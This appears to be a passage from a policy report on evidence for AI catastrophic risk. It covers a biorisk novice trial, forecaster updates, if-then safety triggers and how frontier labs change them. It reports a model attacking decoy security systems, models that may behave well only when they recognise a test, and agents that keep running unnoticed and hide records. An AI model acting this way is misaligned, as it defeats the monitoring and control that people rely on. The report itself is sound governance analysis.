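The trial ran from June to August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. AI companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they can't wait for a study like this before each release.

Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took a team of four more than a year. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another well-known biology benchmark. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams with new weapons would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for research that hasn't been done before.

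METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies apply to every model. If a trial revealed more danger than the quick tests had, the company could strengthen the safeguards on a model it had already released. This works only where the company still controls the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so its developer needs stronger evidence of safety before release.

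METR also separates the decision to start building safeguards from the decision to rely on them. Weak evidence can justify starting to build, because filters take months to develop and improve with use. The safeguards should be ready to switch on by the time a trial shows that a model is dangerous. Waiting for observed attempts or actual harm is worse than waiting for a trial, because the attacker chooses when they happen.

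### The 2025 forecast of epidemic risk

Forecasters can say in advance how much a particular result would change their estimates. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to do this in its study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

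They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some level of ability by early 2026, and for scenarios with added safeguards. The median expert gave these answers:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
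| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent jailbreaks and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The superforecasters' answers to the AI scenarios were similar.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio later found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025. Another scenario, strong performance on long questions about biological threats, had probably come true as well.

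Taken literally, the median expert's answers implied that the risk was already five times the baseline. There are reasons to doubt this. People who expected the result in the 2030s may have imagined it arriving alongside many other advances, such as AI that could coach a beginner through months of laboratory work. The experts also attached slightly more risk to a high score on a written test than to half of all non-experts being able to make a virus, even though the score is much weaker evidence. The difference is small enough to be noise, but the risk attached to the score should have been far lower.

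A forecaster who says that a test result would multiply the risk by five, and then keeps the old estimate when that result occurs, should be able to explain why. Without the earlier forecast, the forecaster could easily decide afterwards that the test had never mattered.

### How forecasters responded to the trial

The institute repeated the exercise with a different panel for the novice trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, before the panel knew the trial's result. By then o3's score was public, but the median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. This survey's question also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that this panel had accepted a fivefold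 increase.

The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to finish the central tasks, and 12% of those without it. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Experts had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. Both errors are reasons not to treat the test as a substitute for the laboratory.

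Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest fall makes sense because the trial tested only one step towards an attack and used models that newer ones would soon replace.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their risk estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the success rate would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid detection. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected only 7% to succeed with AI in 2026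 and 11% in 2030. A 25% success rate with late-2026 models would be a large surprise and a good reason to move biology up the ranking.

### When should a threat move down?

New defences can justify lowering a threat's priority even while models improve. In the institute's 2025 study, AI that let half of non-experts make influenza raised the median expert's risk estimate by 0.95 percentage points, and the two safeguards removed 0.85 of those points. If the experts are right, a government could remove most of the added risk without making any model less capable.

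Safeguards justify a lower ranking only if they are in force. Some of the institute's scenarios also required the most advanced models to be closed-weight, and capable open models are now freely available. A new screening law is weak evidence by itself, because suppliers may ignore it. The evidence would be much stronger if inspectors placed disguised test orders with every large supplier and the suppliers refused nearly all of them. Even then, the lower ranking would depend on continued screening, so cutting the inspectors' budget in response would be a mistake.

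Good behaviour by a model is harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test with decoys, in which a model struggling with a very hard hacking task could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never attacked them.

That is encouraging, but a badly behaved model might also avoid a decoy if it recognised one. If half of badly behaved models would do so, a clean result is only twice as likely from a well-behaved model as from a badly behaved one. An estimated 10% chance that Astra would attack such systems in real use should then fall to about 5%. Evidence that Astra couldn't tell the test from real work would justify a larger reduction.

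### Triggers fixed in advance

A company can limit the temptation to explain away a worrying result by choosing its response beforehand. Karnofsky calls this an if-then commitment. The company commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying the model if necessary.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability thresholds that trigger safeguard requirements. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a "Critical" model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

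With Astra, OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet security requirements it had written itself, so it also controlled how long any pause had to last.

OpenAI's rule for monitoring its own models is much more precise, because it specifies the evidence, the people, the deadline and the action. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

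A trigger also has to come early enough. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds for automated AI research, based on a workshop with 20 participants. A company reaches the lower one when losing its AI agents would hurt its productivity more than laying off half its researchers and software engineers. The higher one concerns AI that could quickly improve itself, or another AI, until it could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions, with fairly little computing power and help from only a handful of people.

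Clymer and colleagues describe these thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", because most of the protections they recommend take more than two years to prepare. A company that waited until it reached a threshold to start work would have most of them at least two years late, so it has to start at an earlier sign. Clymer and colleagues suggest watching how much code AI writes, how long a task it can complete and how helpful staff find it. The amount of code is the weakest of these signs, because it could keep rising without research getting faster. A company could learn more by withholding AI agents from randomly chosen teams for a month and measuring how much those teams slowed down.

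### Who may change a trigger?

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI reviews its list of tracked threats periodically, or when it learns something significant, and can change the list without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

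Some changes tighten the rules and others loosen them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to redirect them or shut them down. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The threshold for "critical" could therefore stay the same even though reaching it no longer ruled out release.

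In August 2026, OpenAI announced another revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting a framework that mostly dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI had a good reason to want rules that also covered training, since a model that can break out of a test environment is dangerous long before release. But the timing raises the same doubt as Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for new weapons. OpenAI did at least rate Astra under the existing wording two weeks after the announcement.

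A company can tighten a trigger at any time, but a looser version should apply only to models it hasn't begun testing, and someone outside the company should have to approve it. If a trigger's wording changes between two models, the company should publish the newer model's result under both versions so that readers can tell whether the risk fell or only the definition changed.

OpenAI already records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". Publishing those conditions would let outsiders notice when one is met.

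### Findings that should move each threat

These findings are examples, and a result much larger or smaller than the one described should count for more or less.

| Threat | Would raise it | Would lower it | Should change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | A repeat of the novice trial in which about 25% succeed with current AI and 5% without; good evidence that AI can identify new viruses capable of causing an epidemic | DNA suppliers refuse nearly all disguised test orders; outbreak detection and vaccine production prove much faster in realistic exercises | Another high score on a virology test that AI already passes; one more year without an attack |
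| Mass persuasion | AI changes votes in a real election far more cheaply than canvassing, including the cost of getting people's attention; a government makes every available chatbot support it | Opposing AI campaigns largely cancel out in field trials; outside auditors get reliable access to chatbots' instructions and records | A fake-account network with millions of posts and few readers |
| Rogue deployment | A company finds agents that kept running unnoticed after their task ended, especially if they hid their records | Outside testers start unauthorised agents inside several AI companies, and monitors quickly find and stop nearly all of them | A model's assurance that it doesn't want to escape; good behaviour on a test it recognised |
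| Cyberattack | Attackers use AI to shut down power or payments across a region for days; someone releases an open model as capable as Astra | Hospitals and utilities install urgent fixes within days instead of a month; the best models repeatedly fail to break into their updated systems | A perfect score on a public test whose answers the model may have seen |
| Automated AI research | AI invents a training method as good as the best human ones without having seen them; progress stays twice as fast over several generations of models | Teams without AI agents work almost as fast as teams with them; companies achieve the security and record-keeping they would need if research sped up | A further rise in the share of code that AI writes |
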